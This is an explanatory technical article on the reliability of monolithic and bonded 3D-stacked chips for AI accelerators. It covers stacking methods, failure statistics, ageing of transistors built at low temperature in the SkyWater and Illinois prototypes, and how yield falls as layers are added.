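# Reliability of monolithic 3D-stacked chips for AI accelerators

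## How chips are stacked and how their reliability is measured

A three-dimensional (3D) chip has several layers of circuits stacked vertically, while an ordinary chip has one. Each layer is a level of transistors or memory cells with its wiring. Manufacturers can join separately made chips into a bonded stack, or they can make a monolithic 3D chip by building each layer directly on the one below, on the same silicon wafer. As of late 2026, the leading AI accelerators (the processors that train and run large AI models) contain bonded stacks. Monolithic 3D logic is still at the prototype stage.

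Stacking brings memory and computing circuits closer together, which saves time and energy, but it also adds ways to fail. Heat from an inner layer must pass through neighbouring layers to escape. A stack also has thousands of joints that a flat chip lacks, and technicians can't open it to replace a broken one. AI data centres run many thousands of accelerators at once, often on a single job, so faults that are rare in one chip occur routinely. Where safety depends on an AI system's output, a chip that produces wrong results can do more harm than one that stops working.

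### Three ways to stack circuits

The stacked memory in today's accelerators uses solder to join its chips. Each chip in the stack also needs through-silicon vias, copper wires that run straight down through the silicon. Silicon Almanac's online explainer *Chips on chips* describes how a factory makes them. The factory etches a deep hole into a finished wafer, lines it with an insulator and a barrier that keeps copper atoms out of the silicon, and plates copper into it. The hole goes only partway through the wafer. A reference via from the Belgian research institute imec is 50 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) deep, while the wafer is 775 µm thick. The factory then grinds silicon off the back until the copper shows. Finally, it adds a microbump, a tiny copper pillar with a cap of solder that melts to join the chip to its neighbour.

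The pitch of such connections is their centre-to-centre spacing. For microbumps it was around 40 µm for years, and SK hynix, a large memory maker, now uses 30 µm. *3D Design Styles* (Franzon, 2019) gives 25 µm and up as typical for both the bumps and the vias. A 25 µm pitch allows 1,600 connections per square millimetre. *Monolithic 3D Integrated Circuits* (Dhananjay, Shukla and colleagues) estimates that a via several micrometres wide loads the circuit driving it as heavily as several thousand logic gates of a 7-nanometre process.

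Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The factory polishes two insulator faces with copper pads set into them until they are almost perfectly flat, with the pads less than 2.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) below the surface, and places the faces together. The insulator sticks on contact. Heating then expands the copper until facing pads touch and fuse. Because the faces must fit so closely, a speck of dust can hold many pads apart.

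Hybrid bonding allows denser connections between chips, and it becomes necessary at pitches of about 10 µm and below, according to *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026). *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026) reports that production lines already work below 10 µm and research prototypes reach 1 µm. *CMOS 2.0* (Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues, 2025) cites a record of 400 nm. At these pitches, a connection between two chips behaves much like a wire in the upper wiring levels of a single chip, so signals can cross without the converter circuits that chips placed side by side need at each end.

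Monolithic construction begins with a finished bottom layer, including its wiring. The factory deposits a thin semiconductor film on top, or bonds on a blank one, and makes new transistors in it. It then etches and fills inter-layer vias, which are nanoscale vertical wires that reach down to the layer below, and can repeat the cycle. Because the factory doesn't have to align two finished chips, the vias can be very small. Dhananjay and colleagues give a pitch of 100 to 200 nm. *A review on monolithic 3D integration* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the highest density so far at 10 million vias per square millimetre, against 100,000 for through-silicon vias. That through-silicon figure is already about sixty times what Franzon's typical pitch allows, so the gap between ordinary practice and the monolithic record is even wider.

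Monolithic stacking is difficult because several steps in making a good silicon transistor need far more than 500 °C, and temperatures above 500 °C would damage the transistors and wiring already in place underneath. The thermal budget is the highest temperature the finished lower layers can survive, and for how long. One way to stay within it is to heat the top film with laser pulses shorter than 100 nanoseconds. Dhananjay and colleagues describe how the film passes 1,400 °C while thin shielding keeps the layer beneath under 150 °C. Another way is to make the upper transistors from materials that don't need such high temperatures, such as carbon nanotubes.

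| Method | Typical pitch | Connections per mm² on a square grid | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder microbumps and through-silicon vias | 25–40 µm | about 600 to 1,600 | Stacked memory in products |
| Hybrid bonding | Below 10 µm in production; 0.4–1 µm in research | 10,000 at 10 µm; 6 million at 0.4 µm | Cache and computing chips in products |
| Monolithic construction | 0.1–0.2 µm | 25 to 100 million | Logic in prototypes only |

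Designers can also combine the methods. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a proposed AI processor, uses hybrid bonds to connect a separate logic chip to DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) built layer by layer on one wafer.

The order of manufacturing steps matters at least as much for reliability as the density does. A maker of bonded stacks can test each chip first and stack only those that pass, known as known-good dies (a die is a single chip before packaging). A maker of monolithic chips cannot select layers this way, so if the third layer is defective, the two good layers under it are lost too, unless the design includes spare circuits.

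### Why AI processors need dense connections to memory

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In its July 2026 description of the Rubin processor, NVIDIA calls this phase fundamentally limited by the memory system. Rubin holds up to 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at up to 22 terabytes per second, so it can read all of it about 76 times a second. If a model filled that memory and every token required every weight, a single user could get at most 76 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Real systems do better by serving many users with each pass, or by using models that require only some of their weights for each token, but memory still limits them. AMD likewise names memory capacity, bandwidth and data movement as the growing constraints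 in its 2026 white paper on the competing MI455X.

Bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each. A standard DDR5 memory module has 64 data wires and delivers 51.2 gigabytes per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a bonded stack of DRAM chips placed beside or on the processor. A stack of the current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data wires that carry 8 gigabits per second each. It delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second, forty times as much as the DDR5 module, though each wire is only slightly faster. HBM sits inside the processor's package because a circuit board has no room for 2,048 wires to one memory device, while a slab of silicon wiring called an interposer can carry them within the package.

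Short connections also save energy. In estimates scaled to a 7 nm process, Franzon put the energy needed to move a 32-bit number at 54 picojoules across a circuit board, 17 across an interposer and 1.1 along a through-silicon via. A 32-bit multiply-and-add takes about 6 picojoules, which is about a ninth of the energy needed to move a number across a board and more than five times the energy needed to move it through a stack.

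### Stacking in the accelerators of late 2026

NVIDIA's Rubin has two very large computing chips in one package, joined by a high-speed link. Only its memory is stacked, with each HBM4 stack twelve chips high.

Tom's Hardware describes AMD's MI455X as having two base chips, which handle cache and communication, each with four computing chips hybrid-bonded on top and six HBM4 stacks alongside. AMD's product page also lists hybrid-bonded computing chips and twelve HBM4 stacks, with a total capacity of 432 gigabytes, which implies twelve memory chips in each stack. AMD expects volume deployments of the racks that house the MI455X in the second half of 2026. Counting the base chip under each stack and the twelve logic chips, one package holds 168 pieces of silicon, and any of them can fail. The package also has two kinds of joint, because the computing chips are hybrid-bonded while HBM4 still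 uses microbumps. According to Silicon Almanac, SK hynix does not expect to use hybrid bonding in its own HBM until HBM5, the generation after next, at the earliest.

Monolithic 3D logic has no comparable product. Dhananjay and colleagues found none in commercial production around 2021, and the announcements of 2026 still concern research. *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits* (Wang, 2026) calls Samsung's stacked transistors a research milestone. IBM reported in June 2026 that its "nanostack" design, which builds transistors on top of transistors, had produced a working inverter, the simplest logic gate. According to Converge Digest, IBM believes manufacturing could begin in about five years. The closest example to a product is a prototype from SkyWater, a commercial US foundry. Memory is ahead of logic, since flash makers have built memory cells upward on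 a single wafer for more than a decade. But flash cells are simple and repetitive, and manufacturers can map out the bad ones, so flash's record is only limited evidence that stacked processors will be reliable.

### How chips fail

A manufacturing defect, such as a missing via or two wires that touch, is present from the start, and a good factory test finds it. A latent defect is also present from the start but passes the tests. For example, a via with a void may conduct well enough on the test bench and then break after six months of heating and cooling.

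Wear-out affects parts that were free of defects at first. Current slowly drags metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks. Voltage breaks down the thin insulators inside transistors, and solder cracks as the materials around it expand and shrink at different rates. Transient errors leave no damage. A particle from a cosmic-ray shower can flip a stored bit without harming the memory cell. Many chips detect and correct flipped bits in memory, but errors inside the arithmetic circuits are harder to catch. A defect or a particle there can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result from hardware that raises no error.

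Plot the failure rate of a large batch of chips against their age and the result usually resembles the cross-section of a bathtub. The rate starts high, because units with latent defects fail early. It falls to a long, low floor, where failures come at random and transient errors add a steady background. Then it climbs as wear-out sets in. The height of the curve is the hazard rate h(t), the chance per hour that a unit which has survived to age t fails next. Engineers often describe each part of the curve with the Weibull formula:

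h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

Here η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The failure rate falls over time when β is below 1 (the left side of the bathtub curve), stays constant when β = 1 (the flat middle), and rises when β is above 1 (the right side).

The bathtub curve describes the failure rate of a population of chips. The rate falls in the first months because the weak chips fail early; individual chips don't improve. Makers know roughly when wear will cause the rate to rise again for a familiar kind of solder joint. For a new kind of joint or transistor material, they have to estimate this from stress tests, since nobody has yet run one for ten years.

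### Putting numbers on reliability

Yield is the share of manufactured devices, layers or chips that work. It mainly affects cost, but low yield also suggests that some of the chips that ship are weakened, because the dust and misalignment that ruin some chips only damage others slightly.

Screening means testing every unit to keep faulty ones from reaching customers. The harshest common form is burn-in, in which the maker runs every unit hot and at raised voltage, typically for hours. Weak units fail in the factory, and the rest ship after they have passed the early period of high failure rates on the bathtub curve. Burn-in uses up some of the life of good units, and it exposes only flaws that heat and voltage make worse. In a stack, the layer that tolerates the least heat limits the burn-in temperature for the whole assembly.

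Chip makers qualify a product for sale by stress-testing a sample of units. The results are evidence about the design and the production process, but they cannot identify individual defective units made later. The lowest failure rate that the results can support depends on how many units the maker tests.

Failure rates are usually given in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. An accelerator rated at 1,000 FIT would fail on average once in a million hours, or 114 years, and a cluster of 10,000 of them would have a failure about every 100 hours, or roughly four days. The 114-year figure does not predict how long a unit will last, because it assumes the constant failure rate of the flat part of the bathtub curve, and units wear out long before then. If the loss of any one memory stack stops the accelerator, the stacks' failure rates add, so twelve stacks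 at 50 FIT each contribute 600 FIT.

No maker can wait ten years for results, so reliability engineers speed up ageing with heat. Many kinds of wear depend on atoms or charges getting over an energy barrier, and heat makes that more frequent. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor, AF, between a temperature in use, T1, and a higher one in the test, T2:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T1 − 1/T2)]

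Both temperatures are in kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, the height of the energy barrier to failure, in electronvolts (eV), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. With Ea = 0.7 eV, a common assumption, a part at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C represents nearly nine years of use at 55 °C.

That result depends heavily on the assumed activation energy. At 0.5 eV the factor drops from 78 to 22, and at 1.0 eV it rises to about 500. Different wear mechanisms have different activation energies, and the right value for a new material may be uncertain. The temperature in use matters as much. If the part runs at 85 °C, the same 1,000-hour test covers little more than a year of use. The formula does not cover some failures, such as particle strikes and cracks from repeated heating and cooling.

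The formula uses the junction temperature, which is the temperature at the transistors. It is always higher than the coolant temperature (45 °C in NVIDIA's Rubin racks), by an amount that depends on the power and on every material between the transistors and the coolant. In a stack, it also differs from layer to layer. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a layer at 105 °C ages 3.3 times as fast as one at 85 °C in the same package, so a single temperature reading for the package can miss the layer that will wear out first.

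If testing every unit before sale can reveal a failure in a stacked chip, the maker can screen it out. If not, someone may be able to bound it, which means stating an upper limit on the failure rate or the temperature, along with the assumptions behind the limit and, where it is statistical, a confidence level. Otherwise, the operator can only detect the failure in use, from an error report, a crash or an answer that turns out to be wrong.

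## The SkyWater chip and the ageing of transistors built at low temperature

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a monolithic 3D chip developed with SkyWater. The foundry built it in Bloomington, Minnesota, on 200 mm wafers with a 90/130 nm process, which was close to the leading edge about twenty years ago. Ordinary silicon circuits form the bottom layer. Carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory sit among the wiring levels above it. The nanotubes, which form the transistors' channels, are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre across. The memory stores each bit as the high or low resistance of a thin oxide film.

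Resistive memory normally needs a silicon transistor to select each cell, so a memory array takes up silicon that could hold other circuits. The new chip selects cells with nanotube transistors instead, which leaves room under the array for more sense amplifiers, the circuits that read the cells, to work at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat chip with the same area and delay. It also reports that the upper devices were processed at 415 °C or less.

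Only the fourfold gain was measured on hardware. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* also mentions gains of up to twelve times, but those come from simulations of taller chips that nobody has built. The simulated AI workloads included some derived from Meta's LLaMA model. The figure of 100 to 1,000 times is a projected improvement in energy-delay product, which is the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes. A thousandfold gain could mean about 32 times less energy and 32 times less time. The fourfold gain is over a flat chip made with the same old process, so it doesn't show that the stacked chip outperforms current accelerators.

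### Making transistors on top of finished wiring

The factory has to do the hottest work first, so it finishes the silicon transistors, which need an anneal (a heat treatment) at about 1,000 °C, before it adds wiring. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (Yu, Srimani and Shulaker, 2024) describes the steps that follow, on wafers where the nanotubes lie between the seventh and eighth wiring levels.

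The factory sets tungsten gates, the transistors' control electrodes, into a flat surface and coats them with aluminium oxide and hafnium oxide, one atomic layer at a time. This coating is the gate insulator, which separates each gate from its transistor's channel. The factory deposits nanotubes on top. Growing nanotubes also takes great heat, but this happens before they reach the wafer, so the circuits below aren't exposed to it. An oxygen plasma then burns away every nanotube outside a channel.

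The next step is to make the metal contacts. Laboratories often do this by lift-off, in which they evaporate metal over a patterned film and then dissolve the film, which carries the unwanted metal away with it. In an MIT thesis, *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, Yu (2024) replaced lift-off with a method closer to normal factory practice, in which the factory etches holes, fills them with tungsten and polishes the surface flat. Last, the factory seals the transistor under 20 nm of aluminium oxide at 200 °C, 50 nm of silicon nitride at 400 °C (the hottest of these steps) and 200 nm of silicon oxide at 350 °C.

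Some nanotubes are metallic and conduct regardless of gate voltage, so a transistor that contains one leaks current when it should be off. Yu and colleagues used nanotubes that were 99.99% semiconducting. Their test transistors were 4 µm wide, with roughly 20 to 50 tubes per micrometre, or 80 to 200 tubes each. At that purity, about 1 to 2% of such transistors would contain at least one metallic tube. Lau (2022), in *A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems*, blames imperfect control of defects and variability for holding back large nanotube circuits. Leakage from metallic tubes is present from the first day, so a maker can screen for them by measuring current with the transistors switched off.

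### What later heat does to the layers below

The thermal budget protects several materials. Semiconductor Digest, in an article on the French research institute CEA-Leti, reports that temperatures above 500 °C damage the metal wiring and the lower transistors' silicide, a compound of metal and silicon that gives a transistor low-resistance contacts. The insulator between the wires is also vulnerable, because advanced processes use a porous glass that insulates well but tolerates heat poorly.

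The heat limit depends on time as well as temperature. In slides from 2018, CEA-Leti researcher Batude gives the limit for copper wiring and porous insulator as 500 °C for two hours. In *Key process steps for high performance and reliable 3D Sequential Integration*, Micoud, Lu and colleagues (2017) found that the porous insulator was reliable after five hours at 550 °C when the wires were tungsten instead of copper. However, tungsten conducts only about a third as well as copper. *Sequential integration* is another name for monolithic 3D construction.

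*Optimization and Benchmarking of Monolithically Stackable Gain Cell Memory for Last-Level Cache* (2025) sets a stricter limit, below 400 °C. SkyWater's 415 °C slightly exceeds that limit but is well within CEA-Leti's. These limits can all be right for their own wires, insulators and heating times, so a thermal budget means little without a heating time and a list of materials.

Adding a layer also reheats every layer beneath it. The bottom layer is reheated once in a two-layer chip and five times in a six-layer chip. A result for two layers therefore can't show whether the taller chips in Stanford's simulations would survive manufacture.

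Engineers check for damage by measuring wire resistance, leakage between wires and transistor current on test structures before and after the heating. The ordinary factory test also catches broken wires and badly degraded contacts, but it may miss a small void in a copper wire. Such a void forces current through a narrower path, which speeds up later wear. Burn-in catches only some of these latent defects.

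### Why transistors made at low temperature drift

Building transistors at low temperature protects the finished layers but leaves the new transistors with poorer gate insulators. An insulator film contains traps, which are misplaced or missing atoms that can capture a charge. While the gate voltage is on, charges from the channel move into the traps and partly cancel the gate's electric field, so the transistor needs more voltage to switch on. The voltage at which it switches on is called the threshold voltage, and its slow shift under voltage and heat is called bias temperature instability. Most digital logic uses both p-type transistors, in which negative gate voltage causes the shift, and n-type transistors, in which positive gate voltage causes it. When the voltage is turned off, some of the charge leaks back out and the transistor partly recovers.

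A drifting transistor usually keeps working, but more slowly. Eventually a signal arrives after the clock edge that should capture it, and the circuit stores a wrong value. Drift can also make two matched transistors differ, which matters in sense amplifiers because they compare very small signals.

In ordinary silicon manufacturing, a short anneal at around 900 °C repairs much of the insulator. In *BTI Reliability Improvement Strategies in Low Thermal Budget Gate Stacks* (2018), Franco, Wu and colleagues from imec and TU Wien tested what happens without this anneal. They made transistors that all had the same silicon oxide and hafnium oxide insulator. They left some unheated after adding the gate, like transistors in an upper layer, and kept others at 525 °C for two hours to imitate a lower layer that is heated while the layer above is built. They then held the gates under voltage at 125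 °C for 1,000 seconds.

Their target was a shift of less than 50 millivolts (mV) in ten years, which they converted to 6 mV in 1,000 seconds. The unheated n-type transistors drifted about 20 times as far as the target allows, and the p-type about 10 times. Transistors heated to 525 °C for two hours nearly met the target. So the heat that can damage a lower layer's wiring also improves its gate insulators. The top layer drifts the most because it isn't heated after it is built.

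The conversion from ten years to 1,000 seconds depends on an assumption. Drift often follows a power law:

ΔV = C × t^α

where ΔV is the threshold shift, t is the time under stress, and C and α come from fitting the data. The two forms of the target imply an α of about 0.17. If the true exponent for a new insulator were 0.25, a transistor that drifted by 6 mV in the test would drift by about 140 mV in ten years, nearly three times the limit. A bound on drift is only as good as the evidence for that exponent, and a test that lasts under 20 minutes supplies little of it.

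Franco and colleagues also used a model fitted to their measurements to explain why the unheated insulator is so poor. Its hafnium oxide had fewer electron traps than that of a commercial 28 nm process, but electrons could reach them much more easily. The traps' average energy was 0.5 eV, about level with the electrons in the channel, compared with 1.2 eV in the commercial process. The traps that affect p-type transistors were nearly twice as dense as in the commercial process and were also closer in energy to the charge carriers in the channel.

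This diagnosis pointed to a remedy that needs no heat, a very thin extra film between the two oxides. The film creates a step in the electric potential, which moves the traps back out of reach. About 0.3 nm of a lanthanum compound cut the drift of n-type transistors by a factor of about eight. For p-type transistors, 1 nm of aluminium oxide cut the drift by a factor of about ten, and 0.2 nm was enough to meet the target. A transistor design that conducts with a weaker field across its insulator also met the target. The team measured these improvements on silicon hardware, but its ten-year claims are extrapolations. imec's *A novel approach for improving gate-stack reliability* describes another remedy for p-type transistors, a treatment with atomic hydrogen at 100 to 300 °C.

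CEA-Leti's results are more mixed. Tsiara, Garros and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of low thermal processes on reliability of high-k/metal gate stacks*, examined individual traps in n-type transistors and found no apparent loss of initial reliability from a lower thermal budget. This seems at odds with the twentyfold excess at imec, although the two groups used different processes and Tsiara and colleagues described the oxide's initial state. Micoud and colleagues improved gate reliability below 525 °C by removing a native oxide from the titanium nitride before the next deposition. By 2020 CEA-Leti had all the steps needed to make a transistor at 500 °C, but it had shown them only on a flat structure. CEA's *Sequential 3D integration soon within reach* still listed gate reliability as needing improvement.

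### Drift in nanotube transistors

Nanotubes let SkyWater avoid the 1,000 °C anneal, but their gate insulator has many traps. Yu and colleagues estimate that the trap density where the tubes meet the oxide is about 1,000 times that of a good silicon transistor. They measured two kinds of drift, both in p-type devices.

The first comes from water in the air. Water molecules settle near the tubes and change the tubes' charge, even in a transistor that has never been switched on. After 90 days in air, the median threshold shift was about 450 mV without silicon nitride in the seal and about 54 mV with it. The median doesn't show how far the worst transistors drifted, and a chip with millions of transistors depends on the worst of them. A pinhole in the nitride would probably act as a latent defect, because the transistor beneath it would drift only over the following weeks. Storing finished chips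 in humid air and then measuring them again would expose some of these defects.

The second kind is bias temperature instability. At 125 °C, with a constant negative gate bias of 1.2 V, the transistors' threshold voltage shifted by 100 mV in about a tenth of a second. When the researchers switched the bias on and off ten million times a second, the transistors had time to recover between pulses and lasted far longer.

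| Transistor | Gate stress at 125 °C | Time under stress | Threshold shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon n-type, no anneal | Constant, 0.7 V above threshold | 1,000 s | about 120 mV | Franco and colleagues |
| Silicon p-type, no anneal | Constant, 0.7 V beyond threshold | 1,000 s | about 60 mV | Franco and colleagues |
| Nanotube p-type | Constant, 1.2 V | about 0.1 s | 100 mV | Yu and colleagues |
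| Nanotube p-type | 1.2 V for half of each cycle | more than 10 s | 100 mV | Yu and colleagues |
| Nanotube p-type | 1.2 V for a fifth of each cycle | more than 1,000 s | 100 mV | Yu and colleagues |

The silicon and nanotube rows can be compared only roughly because they differ in voltage and insulator thickness, but the nanotube figures still fall far short of a service life. In ten years, a transistor under voltage for a fifth of the time accumulates about 63 million seconds of stress, about 60,000 times the 1,000 seconds at which the researchers compared duty cycles.

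Yu and colleagues argue that constant stress is too pessimistic a test, because transistors in working logic switch on and off. This is fair for busy circuits, since the benefit of switching held at every frequency they tried, from 1,000 to 10 million cycles per second. But an idle circuit can hold the same gate voltage for minutes or hours, which puts its transistors under something close to constant stress. An accelerator left on between jobs could therefore age some of its nanotube transistors faster than one that computes all day. Designers can limit this by cutting power to idle blocks or occasionally flipping their inputs.

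Unexpectedly, the drift peaked sooner at 125 °C than at room temperature but was no larger beyond about 1,000 seconds. Recovery took longer at 125 °C. The Arrhenius formula therefore can't simply convert the results of a hot test of these transistors into years of use. Voltage is more useful than heat for accelerating tests, because the drift grew roughly in proportion to the electric field across the insulator once that field was strong.

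The measured drift also depends on how the readings are taken. Older studies often swept the gate voltage slowly and recorded the current, which gave the transistor time to recover and made the drift look smaller. Yu and colleagues interrupted the stress for only about a millisecond per reading, although this still misses any drift that recovers faster than that.

Screening doesn't help much against bias temperature instability, because every transistor drifts, and burn-in at constant gate voltage would use up some of the designer's margin. A maker can instead bound the drift with long tests on samples and run the chip slowly enough to tolerate the worst expected shift. It can also build in a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches more slowly as its transistors age, to detect drift while the chip is in use. But the oscillator only measures ageing in its own transistors, and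 others on the chip may have been under more stress.

### Wear in resistive memory

A resistive memory cell is a film of metal oxide between two electrodes. In the common type, a voltage pulse moves oxygen atoms out of place and leaves a thin conducting path, or filament, through the film. Another pulse breaks the filament. The cell has low resistance when the filament is whole and high resistance when it is broken.

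Each write moves atoms, which wears the cell out. Eventually the filament stops breaking or stops re-forming, and the cell sticks at one value. A cell's endurance is the number of writes it survives. Its retention is how long it keeps its value without power. Retention falls as temperature rises, because heat lets the atoms move out of place. Reading also applies a small voltage, and very many reads can disturb a weak cell. Cells that hold several bits are more delicate because they must keep more than two resistance levels apart.

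The AI workload determines which limit of resistive memory matters most. A cell that survives 100,000 writes would wear out in about 28 hours if it held intermediate results that changed once a second. If it held a model's weights and the operator replaced the model every day, it would take more than 270 years to wear out, and retention and read disturbance would become the main concerns. Resistive memory is therefore better suited to inference than to training.

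To measure endurance, engineers write to sample cells over and over until they fail. The test ruins the cells, so it can put a bound on endurance but can't screen the chips that are sold. To measure retention, they store a pattern, bake the chip and read the pattern back. The Arrhenius formula does apply here, within limits. A short bake can also screen for weak cells if the maker rewrites the memory afterwards. Cells that are stuck from the start are easy to find, and spare cells or error-correcting codes can compensate for a modest number of them.

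Drift in the nanotube transistor can also cause its memory cell to be misread. As the transistor drifts, it passes less current, so a low-resistance cell begins to look like a high-resistance one. The sense amplifier may then read the wrong bit even though the stored filament is intact. Testing transistors and cells separately would miss this, so engineers need to age and test them together.

At the VLSI Symposium in 2023, the SkyWater team compared resistive memory cells that use nanotube selection transistors with cells that use conventional silicon ones. According to Yu's thesis, the same foundry made both kinds on the same wafers. Yu found that they had comparable endurance, retention, write energy and write delay, and that both could store several bits per cell. This is the best reliability evidence for the technology, because sharing a wafer removes many other explanations for a difference.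 Carnegie Mellon also describes the endurance of the 2025 chip's devices as comparable to that of the silicon version.

"Comparable" is a relative claim, and neither the thesis abstract nor Carnegie Mellon's summary gives a number of write cycles, a retention time, a bake temperature or a cell count for it. For the 2025 chip, neither that summary nor Stanford's announcement gives a yield for any layer, a number of working chips or a lifetime. Both also omit before-and-after measurements of the silicon layer, which would show whether 415 °C damaged it. The ageing data from Yu and colleagues cover separate p-type transistors. An operator would also want drift figures for complete memory arrays after months of real use.

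The number of cells tested will matter as much as the measurements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built an array of about a thousand cells that also pairs nanotube transistors with resistive memory (*Fully Integrated 3-D Stackable CNTFET/RRAM 1T1R Array as BEOL Buffer Macro*). If every cell in an array of that size passed a test, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, one gigabyte of memory with one bit per cell would have more than 20 million bad cells.

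## The Illinois three-layer chip and how yield falls as layers are added

In a May 2026 *Nature* paper, a group led by Qing Cao at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign described a monolithic 3D chip with single-crystal silicon transistors in all three layers. The SkyWater chip has them only in its bottom layer because making them requires high heat. Cao's group avoids this limit by doing the hottest steps before adding the silicon to the chip.

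*A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes how the group makes silicon membranes no more than 10 nm thick from a separate donor wafer. A roll laminator presses each membrane onto a wafer that already carries circuits, and the bond forms at 200 °C or less. The membrane is thin enough to bend and follow the surface beneath it, whereas bonding two rigid wafers often leaves voids between them.

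Transistors also need doping, the addition of impurities that control how silicon conducts. Doping usually takes more than 600 °C, and different parts of a conventional transistor need different amounts of it. The group instead dopes the whole film heavily and evenly before the transfer, then builds junctionless transistors, which have no boundaries between differently doped regions. The gate can switch these transistors off only because the film is just 10 nm thick.

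The finished transistors carry about as much current as ordinary silicon ones and at least three to four times as much as monolithic devices made from other materials. O'Boyle also reports that reliability held up but gives no drift measurements. The gate insulators must have gone without the 900 °C anneal that repairs traps, so bias temperature instability is still a concern.

The group built three layers of 625 transistors each and joined them with vertical metal wires. It made logic circuits and cells of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors, spreading each SRAM cell's six transistors over the three layers. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* that stacking shrank the circuits' footprint to as little as a third.

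### From working transistors to a working chip

The group reports that 98 to 100% of individual transistors worked, a figure called the device yield. The share of complete chips that work would be far lower at any commercial size.

At 98% transistor yield, about 12 of the 625 transistors in a layer fail. An SRAM cell needs all six of its transistors, so about 89% of cells (0.98⁶) would work. About one in 2,300 64-bit words would have all 64 cells working.

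A commercial layer might have a billion transistors. If each fails with probability p and the chip has no means of repair, the chance that every transistor works is (1 − p)^(10⁹), which is very close to exp(−p × 10⁹). A 90% yield requires p to be about one in 10 billion. A failure rate of 2% is about 200 million times higher than that.

The top of the reported range doesn't show a low enough failure rate either, because the sample is small. If none of 625 transistors fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.48%, at 95% confidence. To demonstrate a rate of one in 10 billion, the group would have to test about 30 billion transistors without a failure.

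The group made this first demonstration in a university cleanroom and is preparing to move the process to a commercial foundry, where failure rates may fall considerably. Live Science's *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* compares the 625 transistors in each layer with the billions on commercial chips, and calls the step from laboratory to market the big question.

Other experimental transistors are at a similar stage. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports on transistors that imec made with the chip maker TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chip patterns. Their channels are "two-dimensional" semiconductors, sheets at most a few atoms thick. The transistors were made on standard production tools, but these evidently don't guarantee a high yield when the material is new. Of the transistors,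 94% worked, which would give a six-transistor cell a 69% chance of working.

*Three-dimensional integration of two-dimensional field-effect transistors* describes stacked chips made with two-dimensional materials. Its two-layer chip has more than 10,000 transistors in each layer, but its three-layer chip has about 500 in each. The Illinois chip therefore has about as many transistors as other three-layer research chips, and its transistors carry much more current.

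### How yield depends on area and layers

The Poisson model is the simplest way to calculate yield from the number of defects. Suppose that defects land at random, independently of each other, with an average density D per square centimetre, and that any one of them ruins the chip. Divide the circuit's area A into N tiny patches. Each patch has a defect with probability DA/N, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − DA/N)^N. As the patches shrink, this approaches

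Y = exp(−DA)

where Y is the yield. Strictly, A is the critical area, the part of the circuit where a defect would cause a fault. A speck on empty silicon does no harm.

For a 7 nm process, *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) cites a defect density of 0.09 per cm². At that density, a circuit with a critical area of 1.17 cm² has a yield of 90%.

If a designer folds this circuit by cutting it into four equal pieces and stacking them, each piece has a quarter of the area and a yield of 97.4%. The chip works only if all four pieces work, so its yield is 0.974⁴, which is 90% again. Folding reduces the chip's footprint but leaves the total critical area about the same.

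A designer who wants more memory or computing power would add layers of the original size instead. Four full layers have four times the critical area, so the yield drops to 0.9⁴ = 66%, and with twelve layers it drops to 0.9¹² = 28%. Stanford's simulated gains of up to twelve times come from chips with more layers, so the cost of those chips would depend heavily on the yield of each layer.

*Stack up your chips* (Sinha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) takes a more favourable view of folding, citing cost models in which monolithic construction roughly halves the critical area. That would raise the 90% yield to about 95%. A full halving seems optimistic unless the second layer adds very few defects. A two-layer chip has half the footprint of a flat one, but each layer is deposited and etched separately and picks up its own defects. Critical area can still shrink somewhat, because shorter connections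 need less wire and fewer circuits to boost the signal.

Upper layers may well have more defects than the bottom one. *Fault Diagnosis for Resistive Random Access Memory and Monolithic Inter-Tier Vias* (Hung, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes monolithic 3D chips as prone to high defect rates because the manufacturing processes are immature. If the first layer's yield were 90% and a second layer of the same size had five times the defect density, the second layer's yield would be 59% and the two-layer chip's would be 53%. Building each layer also reheats the layers below it, and the vias between layers can fail.

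Very few yields for complete 3D chips are public. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) mentions a three-layer prototype from 2009 with a yield of up to 60%, and says later work achieved higher yields. If each layer had equal losses, a 60% yield for the chip would mean about 84% per layer, including the joints.

### Why one bad layer wastes the good ones

A maker of bonded stacks can avoid much of this multiplication by testing dies before joining them. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* separates stack losses, caused by defects in the dies, from assembly losses, caused by joining them. Testing removes most stack losses but not assembly losses. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating chip costs, calculates assembly losses from failed connections, misaligned dies and, for hybrid bonding, surface particles.

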